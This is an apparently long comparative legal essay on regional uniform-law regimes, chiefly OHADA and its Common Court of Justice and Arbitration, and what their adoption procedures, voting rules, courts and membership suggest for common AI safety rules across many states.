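# What regional uniform law regimes and their courts suggest for common AI rules across many states

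## Uniform law and shared courts: the terms and the regimes compared

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are national or regional, but the companies that build AI systems offer the same system in dozens of countries. A developer may have to report the same accident to many offices, under rules with slightly different wording and different deadlines. If two countries require different tests, an outside auditor who has finished in the first has to start again in the second.

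A workable AI law needs specialists to write it, more specialists to enforce it year after year, and judges who can follow the argument when a developer contests a decision. A state with a few million people may not find these specialists, or may lose them to the companies it regulates. It also has little leverage alone, since a large developer can withdraw its product from a small market for less than it would cost to adapt it.

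Several groups of states already share laws or courts in fields other than AI. Under the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa (OHADA, its French acronym), seventeen countries in West and Central Africa share one set of business statutes and one court that makes final rulings on them. The European Union (EU) makes shared law on a much wider range of subjects, and states in the Andes, East Africa, West Africa and the Caribbean have built their own regional courts. Their record is indirect evidence about what might happen if many states adopted common rules for AI.

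### AI safety rules and AI safety audits

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or behaviour the developer never intended. They may require a developer to test a system for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, keep records, or tell an authority when something goes wrong. Copyright and data-protection laws also bind AI companies, but they have other purposes.

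An AI safety audit is an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether an AI system or its developer meets stated safety requirements. A company's tests of its own system are therefore not an audit, however thorough. Nor is an outside researcher's search for interesting failures, because the researcher isn't checking the system against a requirement. An auditor typically reads the developer's records, repeats some of its tests or runs new ones, and reports whether the requirement has been met. An audit done for one state is useful in another only if the same requirement applies there or the second state agrees to accept the audit anyway.

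### Four ways to bring national rules together

Suppose several neighbouring states want developers to report serious incidents, such as a medical chatbot recommending dangerous doses to patients. They have four main options.

Uniform law is a single text that is law in every member state. For example, if the states all adopted the sentence "a developer shall report a serious incident within fifteen days", with one definition of "serious incident", a developer could read it once and know its duty in all of them.

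Harmonised law brings national laws closer to a common aim or minimum, but their wording still differs. For example, states might agree only that developers must report incidents promptly. One parliament might then set a deadline of three days, another might set thirty, and a third might also require reports of near misses. A developer would have similar duties in each state but would still need a lawyer in each one.

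A model law is a recommended text that each state may enact, change or ignore. If experts drafted the fifteen-day rule as a model law, for example, one state might enact it unchanged, a second might enact it without the penalties, and a third might do nothing.

Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts approvals or certificates issued under another state's rules. A developer that has filed its report in one state and has a receipt need not file again in a second state. The second state saves work, but it depends on the first state's office to read the report properly.

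This section distinguishes uniform from harmonised law as Matthias Lehmann, a law professor in Vienna, does at the start of Jung's *Model EU and Pattern OHADA?* (2026), a volume of conference papers comparing the two organisations. His standard example of uniform law is an EU regulation, and his example of harmonised law is a national statute that carries out an EU directive. Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) draws the same distinction. A regulation is binding in its entirety in all member states, whereas a directive binds a state only as to the result and lets it choose the form and methods. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, gives the working-time directive as an example. The directive sets mandatory rest periods and a ceiling on weekly hours, and each state writes its own law to apply them.

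Lehmann's historical survey also contains examples of the model-law route, though he classifies them as unification. In 1861 the assembly of the German Confederation proposed a general commercial code, which Prussia, Bavaria, Austria and other member states then put into force themselves. In the United States, a commission drafts a Uniform Commercial Code that the states coordinate on voluntarily. A recommended text can evidently spread almost as widely as a binding one if the states want it. The names of these regimes don't reliably indicate which route they take. The American code has "uniform" in its title, while OHADA has "harmonisation" in its name even though its purpose is to make laws uniform, as Dickerson (2016) points out in *The OHADA Common Court of Justice and Arbitration*.

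Uniform texts also leave some matters to national law. Lehmann mentions the EU regulation on credit-rating agencies, which makes the agencies liable to investors but leaves the definitions of "damage" and "gross negligence" to national law. Under OHADA's *Amended treaty on the harmonization of business law in Africa* (2008), a common statute may create a criminal offence, but each state sets the punishment. An AI reporting rule that followed either pattern could set the same deadline in every state, but the consequences of missing it could differ greatly between states.

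Lawyers and economists disagree about whether uniform law is worth having. Sceptics argue that states with different laws can experiment and copy what works, and they cite American company law, which varies by state without obvious harm to trade. Lehmann accepts part of this. He thinks firms need uniform law much less where they can choose by contract which country's law applies to them, and most where the rule must bind third parties who never agreed to that choice. He is writing about private commercial law and largely sets safety regulation aside. Still, his test suggests that choosing the law by contract is poorly suited to AI safety duties, since a developer and its customer cannot contract out of a third country's regulation.

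### How a common rule takes hold inside a state

A common rule is directly applicable if it binds people and courts in a state without a national act. EU regulations are directly applicable, and so are OHADA's statutes, called Uniform Acts. Without direct applicability, the fifteen-day rule would be only a promise between governments until each parliament enacted it.

Primacy means that the common rule prevails over conflicting national law, whether earlier or later. If a state has an old medical-secrecy statute that forbids hospitals to release records needed for an incident report, the statute gives way, but only as far as it conflicts with the common rule. Primacy over later laws matters at least as much, because otherwise any parliament could undo the common rule with an ordinary statute.

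OHADA's founders wrote primacy into Article 10 of their treaty. In the EU, the European Court of Justice created the doctrine, proclaiming it in a ruling of 15 July 1964 (Mańko, 2024, *Costa v Enel judgment*). The EU treaties still do not contain the principle, although the conference that produced the current treaty recalled it in an annexed declaration (EUR-Lex). OHADA's court has read Article 10 broadly. According to Dickerson, it concluded in a 2001 opinion requested by Côte d'Ivoire that a Uniform Act abrogates national laws that are identical to it as well as those that conflict with it.

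Even with both properties in place, the same words can mean different things in different states. One state's supreme court may hold that a "serious incident" requires an injury, while a neighboring state's court counts a near miss. To prevent this, states set up a shared court to interpret their common rules. Shared courts differ considerably in how they receive cases, but two arrangements recur.

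In the final-appeal model, the shared court hears appeals from national courts and decides the case itself. In OHADA's version, national courts try the dispute and hear the first appeal, and the next appeal goes to the Common Court of Justice and Arbitration (CCJA) in Abidjan. If the CCJA quashes the national decision, it rules on the merits without sending the case back. Dickerson describes it as the highest national court of each member state on matters of OHADA law. Under the treaty, it cannot hear appeals against decisions imposing criminal penalties.

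In a preliminary reference, a national court asks the shared court a question of law and then decides the case itself. This is the EU's main device for keeping interpretation uniform. For example, a national judge hearing a developer's challenge to a fine would ask the court in Luxembourg whether "serious incident" covers near misses, then use the answer to decide whether the developer owes the fine.

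### The regimes compared

| Regime | Founded | Present members | Subject matter | Court | How cases reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHADA | 1993 | 17 | Business law: companies, secured loans, insolvency, debt recovery, accounting, arbitration and more | CCJA, Abidjan | Appeal by a party after the national court of appeal, or referral by a national supreme court; also requests for opinions |
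| European Union | 1957, as the European Economic Community | 27 | The single market and many other fields | Court of Justice of the EU, Luxembourg | Preliminary references; actions by the European Commission or a state against a member state; direct challenges to EU acts |
| Andean Community | 1969 | 4 | Trade and common rules in fields such as intellectual property | Court of Justice of the Andean Community, Quito | Preliminary references; non-compliance actions against a member state; challenges to Community acts |
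| East African Community | 1999 | 8 | Customs union, common market and the Community treaty | East African Court of Justice, Arusha | Direct cases by residents, states or the Secretary General; preliminary references |
| ECOWAS (Economic Community of West African States) | 1975 | 12 | Trade and free movement; human rights since 2005 | ECOWAS Court of Justice, Abuja | Direct cases, including human-rights claims by individuals |
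| Caribbean Court of Justice | 2001 | 12 for the regional trade treaty, 5 of them also for final appeals | The Caribbean single market; national law on appeal | The court itself, Port of Spain | Direct cases and references under the treaty; appeals from national courts of appeal |
| Unified Patent Court | 2013 | 18 | European patents | Divisions in several cities; Court of Appeal in Luxembourg | Direct suits by patent owners and their competitors |

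The EU has 27 members but may grow. Its governments agreed in June 2026 to open accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova, according to The Irish Times' *All EU members agree to open accession talks for Ukraine and Moldova* (2026). ECOWAS had fifteen members until Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025.

A court can also start work many years after the founding date. Mendoza Neyra (2020), in *El Tribunal de Justicia de la Comunidad Andina*, dates the Andean court's influence on integration from 1984, fifteen years after the Community began. States signed the patent court agreement in February 2013, and it entered into force for the first seventeen of them in June 2023; Romania followed in September 2024, according to the list kept by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

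The regimes in the table give private parties very different standing. In the Andean Community, private parties can bring a non-compliance action when a state's breach affects their rights. The Community's General Secretariat and the member states can also bring one. García Brito's *La acción de incumplimiento como garantía de la eficacia del derecho comunitario* treats this action as the judicial guarantee that Andean law has effect. At the Unified Patent Court, nearly all cases are private litigation. The European Patent Office's guide *What competence does the Unified Patent Court have?* lists suits for infringement, for a declaration of non-infringement and for revocation of a patent. The court's exclusive jurisdiction has a temporary exception. According to the court, litigants may still take disputes over older-style European patents to national courts during a seven-year transition,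 and such patents can also be removed from its jurisdiction altogether.

Of the seven regimes, only OHADA combines the same text, word for word, in every member state with a court that hears final appeals on that text from national courts. The Caribbean court also hears final appeals, but in that role it mostly applies each country's own law. The EU has many uniform texts but leaves the final decision in most private disputes to national judges. OHADA's combination of the two is the main reason it gets more space here than its economic weight would suggest.

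Fourteen African states, most of them former French colonies, signed the OHADA treaty at Port Louis, Mauritius, in October 1993, during an economic crisis in which investment had fallen sharply. In its own history, OHADA attributes investors' distrust largely to legal insecurity, because business rules were outdated, varied from country to country and were hard to find, and courts were slow and short of trained staff. Dickerson is more critical but does not contradict this account. She describes a regime that governments imposed from the top down to attract foreign investors, on the assumption that those investors would prefer laws they already knew. OHADA lists ten Uniform Acts today, while Jung counts eleven.

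### Adoption, judicial capacity and enforcement

It is easy to call a regime like OHADA a success or a failure without saying at what. Three measures keep the questions apart.

Adoption covers both which states take on the common text and how far people and firms there use it. A membership count measures only the first. All seventeen OHADA states have the Uniform Acts as law, yet Dickerson observes that a substantial majority of their workers do business without the benefit of formal law.

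Judicial capacity is the ability of the courts, shared and national, to decide the cases that come to them. It depends on the number of judges, their expertise, the languages they work in, and funding. One rough indicator is the clearance rate, which is the number of cases decided in a period divided by the number filed. A court that receives 100 cases in a year and decides 80 has a clearance rate of 0.8 and ends the year with 20 more pending cases than it started with. The figure can mislead, since a court may have no backlog only because nobody uses it.

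Enforcement concerns whether the losing company pays, or the losing government changes its law, after a judgment. Judicial authority is how far people follow a court's rulings. It is narrow if only the parties comply, intermediate if others in similar disputes also adjust their conduct, and extensive if the whole legal profession treats the rulings as law. Intermediate authority would matter a great deal for AI rules, because no regulator can sue every developer and most of the effect has to come from companies that were never in court.

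A regime may do well on one of these measures, such as adoption, and badly on another.

Seven regimes are too few for statistical inference, and they differ in almost everything that might explain their results, including wealth, the strength of national courts, colonial history and how freely judges can rule against governments. They are also not independent of one another. OHADA's founders modelled its institutions on the EU's, according to Jung, and every member of the patent court is an EU state. Six OHADA countries also belong to ECOWAS, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo belongs to both OHADA and the East African Community. The selection also favours regimes that survived, because regional schemes that collapsed early leave little case law to study (an earlier East African Community broke up in 1977). Comparison can still show that an arrangement is workable under some conditions,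 or identify the step at which it broke down. It cannot show how likely an AI regime would be to succeed, and the claim that OHADA proves common AI rules are possible needs an argument about how closely business law resembles AI safety.

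## How a common text becomes binding law in every member state

The ministers of OHADA's seventeen member states can rewrite company law in all of them with a single vote, without any national parliament taking part. The states consented to this once, when they ratified the OHADA treaty, and every Uniform Act since then has relied on that consent.

### From draft to binding text

The revised OHADA treaty limits the subjects that common rules can cover (OHADA, 2008). Article 2 lists company law, debt recovery, secured loans, enforcement, insolvency, arbitration, labour law, accounting, sales and transport. The Council of Ministers, made up of each state's ministers of justice and finance, may add any other subject by unanimous vote if it serves the treaty's purpose. AI is not on the list, so the ministers would first have to agree that rules for AI developers count as business law. That is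 harder to argue for a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities than for a rule on software sales.

The Permanent Secretariat, OHADA's executive office in Yaoundé, writes the draft and sends it to the governments, which have ninety days to comment in writing. The Secretariat can double that period for a difficult text. National committees are supposed to pass on the views of the legal profession at this stage. The treaty doesn't mention these committees, and Dickerson describes them as relatively elite and typically captive to their governments.

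The draft then goes to the CCJA with the states' comments. The court has sixty days to give an opinion on whether the draft is consistent with the treaty, so the judges review a text they may later have to interpret in a dispute. The Secretariat then settles the final wording and puts it on the agenda of the next Council meeting. The Council must meet at least once a year.

Article 8 requires a unanimous vote, but only among the states "present and voting". At least two thirds of the members, or twelve of the seventeen, must be represented, and an abstention does not block an act. A state can therefore stop an act only by sending a minister who votes against it, and an act can become law in a country whose minister did not attend.

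After the ministers vote, the Secretariat has sixty days to publish the act in OHADA's official journal. The act applies ninety days after publication, unless it sets another date. Dickerson counts the ninety days from adoption, which was the rule in the original treaty (OHADA 1993). Under that treaty, an act could enter into force before publication, but nobody could invoke it against another person until thirty days after publication. States also publish the text at home, but a government cannot delay an act by failing to publish it.

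The company-law revision followed this timetable. The ministers adopted OHADA's *Acte uniforme révisé relatif au droit des sociétés commerciales* (2014) in Ouagadougou on 30 January 2014. The journal published it on 4 February, and it took effect ninety days later, on 5 May.

If every deadline runs its full length, the steps take 300 days, plus the time spent drafting and waiting for a Council meeting. OHADA's mediation act came close to that pace. Its preamble, in OHADA (2017), refers to a work programme of 30 March 2017 and a court opinion of 5 and 6 October, and the journal published the text on 15 December. Under the ordinary ninety-day rule, the act became law in seventeen countries the following March, less than a year after the ministers set the programme. According to the preamble of OHADA's *Acte uniforme relatif au droit de l'arbitrage* (2017), the judges considered a revised arbitration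 statute at the same session.

### What happens to the old national law

Article 10 mentions only national law that conflicts with a Uniform Act. In *Avis n° 1/2001/EP* (2001), an opinion for Côte d'Ivoire, the CCJA concluded that a Uniform Act also repeals identical national provisions, unless the Act itself makes an exception, and that states may not pass new ones.

Repealing a national statute that duplicates a common rule prevents the two from diverging later. Suppose one state kept an older statute worded exactly like a common fifteen-day rule for reporting AI incidents. Its parliament could later change the deadline in the statute to thirty days. Its supreme court could also interpret the statute in its own way, while companies assumed they were following the common rule.

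According to the opinion, a repealed "provision" may be an article, a paragraph or just one sentence, and the rest of the statute survives where it does not conflict. States do not have to pass repealing laws, which the court regarded as superfluous. Tax law is outside OHADA's field, but tax offices that seize property through the debt-recovery act's procedures must follow its rules.

In *Droit communautaire et droit national dans l’espace OHADA*, Mbaye, then a law lecturer in Dakar, wrote that the court's opinion had made the position less clear. He asked how provisions that merely do not conflict can remain if identical ones disappear. A judge facing two texts with the same content has to choose one. Choosing the national text defeats the purpose of unification, but choosing the Uniform Act leaves the national text with no function. Mbaye is now OHADA's Permanent Secretary, according to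 ManationTogo's *OHADA : le Président du Conseil félicité pour ses efforts* (2026).

The two halves of the opinion can probably be reconciled. The Uniform Act displaces national provisions that deal with the same matter but leaves in force those that deal with matters it leaves open. Mbaye accepts that national law is useful for filling gaps, but he gives an example from Senegal where the opposite happened, and the repeal of one part of a national code also removed the country's rules on the nationality of companies.

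Lawyers still have to work out which provisions have been repealed. Nobody has to publish a list, so repealed provisions can remain in a statute book for years. Mbaye prefers the formula in the debt-recovery act, which repeals all national provisions on the matters it covers. A common AI statute would need a repeal clause at least that explicit, because its duties would overlap with existing law on medical devices, consumer products and personal data.

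### Vetoes, stalled drafts and slow revisions

Any state present at the vote can veto a Uniform Act. According to Dickerson, though, problems often arose before a veto. A former head of legal affairs at OHADA said the Council was frequently paralysed by ministers who did not want to be second-guessed at home. A justice minister who is powerful in the ministry may still lose the job over an unpopular vote in Yaoundé or Lomé.

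The 2008 revision added a Conference of Heads of State and Government in an attempt to move this pressure upwards. The Conference can rule on any question about the treaty, by consensus or, failing that, by an absolute majority of the states present. However, it does not adopt Uniform Acts, and Article 8 still requires the ministers to be unanimous. Dickerson thought in 2016 that it was too early to judge the new body. It now looks like a minor factor at best, since allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported in July that the last Conference had taken place thirteen years before.

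Two large projects, on contract law and labour law, never reached the end of the procedure. The Belgian professor Marcel Fontaine wrote a full preliminary draft on contract law (Fontaine 2004, *OHADA Uniform Act on Contract Law*) at the request of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for private law. Monsenepwo (2024), in *The Unidroit Principles and the harmonization of contract law*, says that OHADA abandoned the project. Jung still lists both projects as preliminary drafts in 2026, so their formal status is unclear, but there is no contract law act twenty-two years after Fontaine's draft. The veto is only one possible cause. Practising lawyers also resisted the draft, and local customs about contracts differ widely, sometimes within one country.

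Labour law was among the treaty's original subjects. OHADA had a complete draft in November 2006, the *Avant-projet d’Acte uniforme relatif au Droit du Travail* (2006), and another in October 2010, the *Projet d’Acte uniforme relatif au droit du travail* (2010). *Regionalization of Labour Law in Africa* links the difficulties with the labour act to the need for seventeen governments to agree on a binding text in a politically sensitive field. AI safety rules may be sensitive too, particularly where a government uses the systems itself or hopes to attract their developers.

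Eleven Uniform Acts are in force in 2026, although OHADA's own list has ten and appears to leave out a 2022 act on accounting by non-profit bodies. Seven have had a major revision. The intervals below show how long each old version remained law, which is longer than officials spent working on the new one.

| Uniform Act | First adopted | Revised | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commercial law | April 1997 | December 2010 | 13 years 8 months |
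| Secured transactions | April 1997 | December 2010 | 13 years 8 months |
| Companies | April 1997 | January 2014 | 16 years 9 months |
| Accounting | 2000 | January 2017 | about 17 years |
| Insolvency | April 1998 | September 2015 | 17 years 5 months |
| Arbitration | March 1999 | November 2017 | 18 years 8 months |
| Debt recovery and enforcement | April 1998 | October 2023 | 25 years 6 months |

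Most of the dates for the current versions come from Lehmann's chapter in Jung. Dickerson (2005) dates the original company act to 17 April 1997, and CCJA's *Arrêt n° 001/2001, ETB c/ CFCF* (2001) treats the original debt-recovery act as applying from 10 July 1998. The acts on road transport, cooperatives, mediation and non-profit accounting have had no comparable revision.

The median interval is about seventeen years. That alone doesn't show that the unanimity rule causes delay, since company law can work tolerably well for decades without a rewrite, and national legislatures also leave commercial codes alone for long periods. The adoption process itself offers better evidence of delay. The CCJA gave its opinion on the company-law revision on 9 November 2012, but the ministers didn't adopt the text until almost fifteen months later. Between 2003 and 2010, the Council adopted no new act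 and no major revision. This is consistent with the account of paralysed ministers, but also with officials and courts being busy absorbing eight new statutes.

The Council can pass regulations and decisions more easily because they need only an absolute majority. L'Union's *61e session de l'OHADA* (2026) reports that the ministers approved six of them and an internal audit charter in July 2026, but it mentions no Uniform Act. A seventeen-year interval would be far too long for a rule that names particular tests for AI models, which is one reason to keep such details in annexes that a smaller body can update.

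### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose that a draft is popular and each of seventeen states approves it with probability 0.95. If the states decide independently, the probability that all approve is 0.95 multiplied by itself seventeen times:

0.95^17 ≈ 0.42

So a text that each government is very likely to accept fails more often than it passes. If twelve votes are enough, the draft fails only when six or more states refuse, and the probability of success is about 99.99%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of support.

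| Chance that each state approves | All 17 approve | At least 12 approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 99.99% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 89% |

For a draft to have a 90% chance of unanimous approval, each state would need to be about 99.4% likely to approve it. Support that strong is rare for any rule that costs somebody money.

OHADA's softer version of unanimity helps somewhat, because an abstention doesn't block a text. If a state that dislikes a text abstains half the time instead of voting no, each state's chance of vetoing it falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of adoption rises from 42% to about 65%. If only the twelve states needed for a quorum attend and all of them vote, the chance of adoption is 54%. Diplomats can therefore improve a text's chances considerably by persuading a reluctant minister to abstain or miss the meeting.

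The weak assumption here is that states vote independently. OHADA's members share a legal tradition, receive advice from many of the same donors and watch what their neighbours do. If they all voted alike, the chance of unanimity would be 95%, and so would the chance of getting twelve votes. But objections could also be spread out, with one state disliking the penalties, another the deadline and a third the French drafting style. In the worst case, no two states object to the same draft, so their 5% chances of objecting add up and the probability of unanimity is only 15%.

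States also bargain. The Secretariat can revise a draft in response to their comments before anyone votes, which raises the chance of agreement, often by making the text weaker or vaguer. A government that knows its vote is indispensable has a reason to hold out for a concession, which lowers the chance of agreement. OHADA's formal voting record can't show which effect is larger, because drafts without enough support tend never to reach a vote. The 42% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular act, but it does show that when every state has a veto, agreement becomes less likely as membership grows, even among friendly governments. With twenty-seven states, the same calculation gives 25%.

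### Majority voting, national enactment and ratification

Most EU legislation can pass without the agreement of every member state. The European Commission proposes a text, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must accept it. The Council normally needs only a qualified majority, which means 55% of the states (fifteen of the twenty-seven) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a text fails only the population test, it still passes unless at least four states oppose it. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the majority is a share of all members, whereas in OHADA an abstention does not block a text.

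Once adopted, a regulation such as the EU AI Act binds even the states that voted against it. States typically have about two years to pass national laws implementing a directive, and the Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court. The EU still requires unanimity on some subjects that governments consider sensitive, such as taxation.

Majority voting hasn't produced uniform law in every subject. Lehmann observes in Jung that the EU has made great progress with uniform rules on competition, product safety and marketing, while its private law still differs between member states. OHADA went much further in commercial law despite a stricter voting rule, so the political will to unify a subject may matter more than the number of votes required. Still, the subjects where the EU has advanced most are closer to AI safety than sales contracts are.

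The West African Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency, is a closer comparison because all eight also belong to OHADA. Its ministers adopted a uniform banking law on 16 June 2023, according to Koné (2026) in *L’intégration normative à deux vitesses de la nouvelle loi uniforme*. Despite its name, the law is not directly applicable, and each state must enact it.

Senegal's parliament adopted the common banking law on 11 February 2025, almost twenty months after the ministers had agreed on it (Sylla, 2026, *2025 : une année d’hyperinflation réglementaire et de conformité au Sénégal*). By August 2026 Benin had also adopted it, but the other six states had not (Ncube, 2026, *West African Banking Reform Creates a Two-Speed Integration in UMOA*). Banks in a single currency area were therefore working under different statutes more than three years after the ministers' agreement. In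 Côte d'Ivoire, an economic committee of the National Assembly approved a banking bill on 4 November 2026, with all forty members present in favour (KOACI, 2026, *Côte d'Ivoire : Les députés valident deux réformes stratégiques pour les banques*). The bill appears to be the same law, although the committee's approval does not enact it.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject allows, because the same eight governments used one procedure for company law and another for banking law. Under OHADA's procedure, the ninety days run for all of them at once. The comparison is imperfect because Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, three of the six states that had not enacted the banking law by August, have had coups since 2020 that disrupted ordinary parliamentary business. National enactment can also succeed, as it did when Senegal passed earlier versions of the banking law in 1990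 and 2008. But it does not make the law fully uniform until the last state acts, and a developer subject to an AI law adopted this way would have to follow several legislatures to know which version applied where.

Ratification can be even slower. The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, in June 2014. The convention needed ratification by fifteen of the Union's fifty-odd members to enter into force, which it did in June 2023, almost nine years later. It bound only the states that had ratified it.

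OHADA also had to wait for ratifications, but only of the treaty itself, which was signed in October 1993 and in force by September 1995, and of its 2008 revision, which took about seventeen months. Once the treaty was in force, members could adopt each new act without ratifying it. This difference matters greatly for AI rules that will need frequent amendment, because under a convention like Malabo, a state that ratified the first text would have to decide again whether to accept each substantial change.

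### The objection from democracy

OHADA's procedure makes a common law easier to adopt because seventeen national parliaments don't have to debate it, but this also means that citizens' elected representatives have no say. They cannot propose an amendment to a Uniform Act or vote it down, and OHADA has no parliament of its own to do so in their place. French lawyers prepared many of the early drafts, which added to the democratic deficit. Lehmann lists democratic self-determination among sceptics' reasons for preferring separate national laws.

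The complaint is partly legal, because a treaty that transfers lawmaking power may conflict with a national constitution that reserves that power to parliament. The legal scholar Kagisye notes that not every OHADA state checked for such a conflict before joining. Where the question arose, states found practical ways around it but, in his view, left the constitutional problem unsolved.

Defenders of OHADA can reply that the states consented when they ratified the treaty, that ministers answer to their governments at home, and that no state can be outvoted, because its minister can always refuse. In the EU, a state can be outvoted, but voters elect a European Parliament that shares in the decision, and national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal should be left to the states.

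The reply is convincing when a country's minister was present and voted for the act, but much less convincing about what happens after adoption. A newly elected government that dislikes a Uniform Act cannot repeal it on its own, and can amend it only if every other voting state agrees. The country could have vetoed the act before adoption, but now any other voting state can veto a change that the country's voters want. Consent to the treaty in the 1990s is also a weak justification for laws on subjects that the ministers may add later.

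Governments already have at least ninety days to comment on a draft, and the treaty does not prevent them from publishing it, holding a parliamentary hearing and instructing the minister before the vote. These steps do not require seventeen separate enactments. The case for taking them is stronger for AI rules than for accounting law, because voters cannot easily leave it to specialists to decide how much risk to accept from a technology.

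## Which states join, which leave, and who uses the law

Joining a common regime, accepting its court and using its law are separate steps, although "adoption" can refer to all three. OHADA's members accepted its court when they joined, because the court is part of the treaty, yet much of their commerce still takes place outside the Uniform Acts. In the Caribbean, twelve states share a trade treaty and a court to interpret it, but seven of them send their ordinary appeals to other courts.

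### From fourteen signatories to seventeen members

Fourteen states signed the OHADA treaty in 1993. Guinea-Bissau and Guinea joined later, as did the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012, and no member has left. According to OHADA (2026), the seventeen members have more than 350 million people in total, and membership is open to any state in the African Union.

In practice, membership has followed older legal and monetary ties. All fourteen signatories used the CFA franc or the Comorian franc, both guaranteed by France, and most had inherited French commercial law. Bashi Rudahindwa (2018) points out in *OHADA and the Making of Transnational Commercial Law in Africa* that the members whose law came from Portugal, Spain or Belgium also belong to the civil-law tradition. The three newcomers therefore had less to change than Ghana or Kenya would have, which makes their accession weak evidence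 that states from a different legal tradition can adopt a uniform text.

Burundi may become OHADA's eighteenth member. In May 2026 OHADA held a three-day conference in Bujumbura on the country's possible accession, and Burundi's justice minister told OHADA's Permanent Secretary that his country had a strategic interest in considering it. Burundi has completed a feasibility study. On 28 May the president of its Supreme Court agreed to plan further meetings on a formal framework for cooperation, according to OHADA's *Judicial Diplomacy*.

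OHADA's newsletter describes all this as a milestone towards membership, but none of it commits Burundi to anything. The participants also discussed how the CCJA would relate to Burundi's Supreme Court, which would no longer be the final court for business law. Burundi's accession wouldn't show whether OHADA can attract common-law states, since Burundi's law is of Belgian origin, like that of the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. It would, however, add an eighteenth state that could veto decisions in the Council of Ministers.

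### Why English-speaking states have stayed out

None of West Africa's English-speaking states has joined OHADA, although Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Gambia belong to ECOWAS alongside OHADA members. Nigeria's population alone is well over half that of OHADA's seventeen members combined.

These countries follow the common law, in which past judgments are themselves a source of law and lawyers read each statute together with the cases on it. A civil-law judge starts from the code, treats it as a complete system and reasons from its general principles to the dispute. If Ghana joined OHADA, the Uniform Acts would displace its statutes on companies, insolvency and secured loans, along with much of the case law interpreting those statutes. Bashi Rudahindwa lists the burdens of such a change, which include adapting existing rules and institutions and retraining judges, lawyers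 and academics. Ghana's supreme court would also have to give up final appeals in business cases to a court that works mainly in French.

It is unclear what Ghana would get in return. Bashi Rudahindwa sees little empirical evidence that differences between national laws seriously impede cross-border business. He thinks firms care much more about consistent court decisions and enforceable rules. If he is right, a Ghanaian exporter would gain more from a reliable court in Lomé than from Ghana having the same company statute as Togo.

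OHADA has some experience with the common law because Cameroon is a member. Eight of Cameroon's ten regions are French-speaking. The other two, the North-West and South-West, were once under British administration and still use the common law on subjects the Uniform Acts don't cover. Dickerson did much of her research in the South-West, reasoning that if the CCJA had authority there, it almost certainly had authority in French-speaking areas too.

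She found that the acts relied on institutions that the English-speaking regions lacked. The debt-recovery act gives disputes over enforcement to the judge for urgent matters, a post familiar to French-trained lawyers. Courts in the English-speaking regions had no such judge, so they gave the role to the president of the lowest trial court, who could then in effect reverse an appeal court's decision. In April 2007, almost nine years after the act took effect, Cameroon corrected this with a national law that allows a judge for urgent matters at whichever level is hearing the case.

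Local lawyers did try to learn the new law. In 2005 the bar associations of the two regions backed a series of workshops on the Uniform Acts, and for the second, judges closed the courts for the day so that lawyers could attend. But in October 2016 lawyers in the same regions went on strike, partly to demand an English translation of OHADA law. In June 2026 OHADA and Cameroon's bar signed a partnership agreement that includes work on using the law in both languages. The head of the bar praised OHADA's translations and its diploma courses in English.

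So common-law lawyers can work with a civil-law text if they have translations and training, and if parliament occasionally passes a law to fix problems. But the English-speaking regions had to use the text, while an independent state can refuse to join because of the same difficulties. An AI statute might meet less resistance at first, because most countries have little AI case law to displace. Its rules on liability and evidence would still have to fit with much older national law.

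### Joining the treaty without the final court

The Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) has two jurisdictions. Members of the Caribbean Community must accept its rulings on the regional treaty, as Blake (2026) explains in *Appreciating the CCJ*, but each state decides whether the court also hears final appeals from its national courts. Blake is a former assistant secretary-general of the Community and clearly favours the court.

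Twelve states have accepted the court's treaty jurisdiction, but only five use the court for final appeals: Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana and Saint Lucia. Jamaica Gleaner (2025) counts eleven states as eligible to do so. Saint Lucia switched most recently, in 2023. Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and several smaller states still send final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which was once the highest court for Britain's colonies.

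A Jamaican importer who challenges a tariff under the regional treaty would therefore take the case to the CCJ in Port of Spain. If the same importer sued a supplier over a contract, the last appeal would go to London.

Jamaica itself suggested a Caribbean court of appeal in 1970. Blake recalls the objections that delayed it: politicians might interfere, governments might not pay on time, and the region had few candidates for the bench. Some senior lawyers also enjoyed the prestige of appearing in London. The founders dealt with the practical objections. An independent commission appoints the judges, and the heads of government can reject its candidate for president but cannot propose another. A trust fund pays for the court, so governments cannot cut off its funding. According to Blake, a German review in 2020 endorsed many aspects of this structure.

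Yet more than twenty-one years after the court opened, most of the eligible states have not switched. Blake blames a lingering lack of self-confidence, which is hard to test, but the role of national politics is easier to document. To switch, a state has to change its own laws, often including its constitution. Voters in Grenada and in Antigua and Barbuda rejected the change in referendums in November 2018. In October 2026 Jamaica's justice minister, Delroy Chuck, said the country's final court should be Jamaican, with London keeping the role for now, according to The Rio Times' *Jamaica Justice Minister Says the Final Court Should Be Jamaican, Not Caribbean* (2026).

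Trinidad and Tobago is the most awkward case because it hosts the CCJ but still sends appeals to the Privy Council. In July 2026, it had the most appeals there for the fifth year running, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *T&T recorded as country with most appeals to Privy Council* (2026). In November, Guyana's president, Irfaan Ali, renewed the call for other countries to switch to the CCJ, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana’s president urges Caribbean countries to become full members of the CCJ* (2026).

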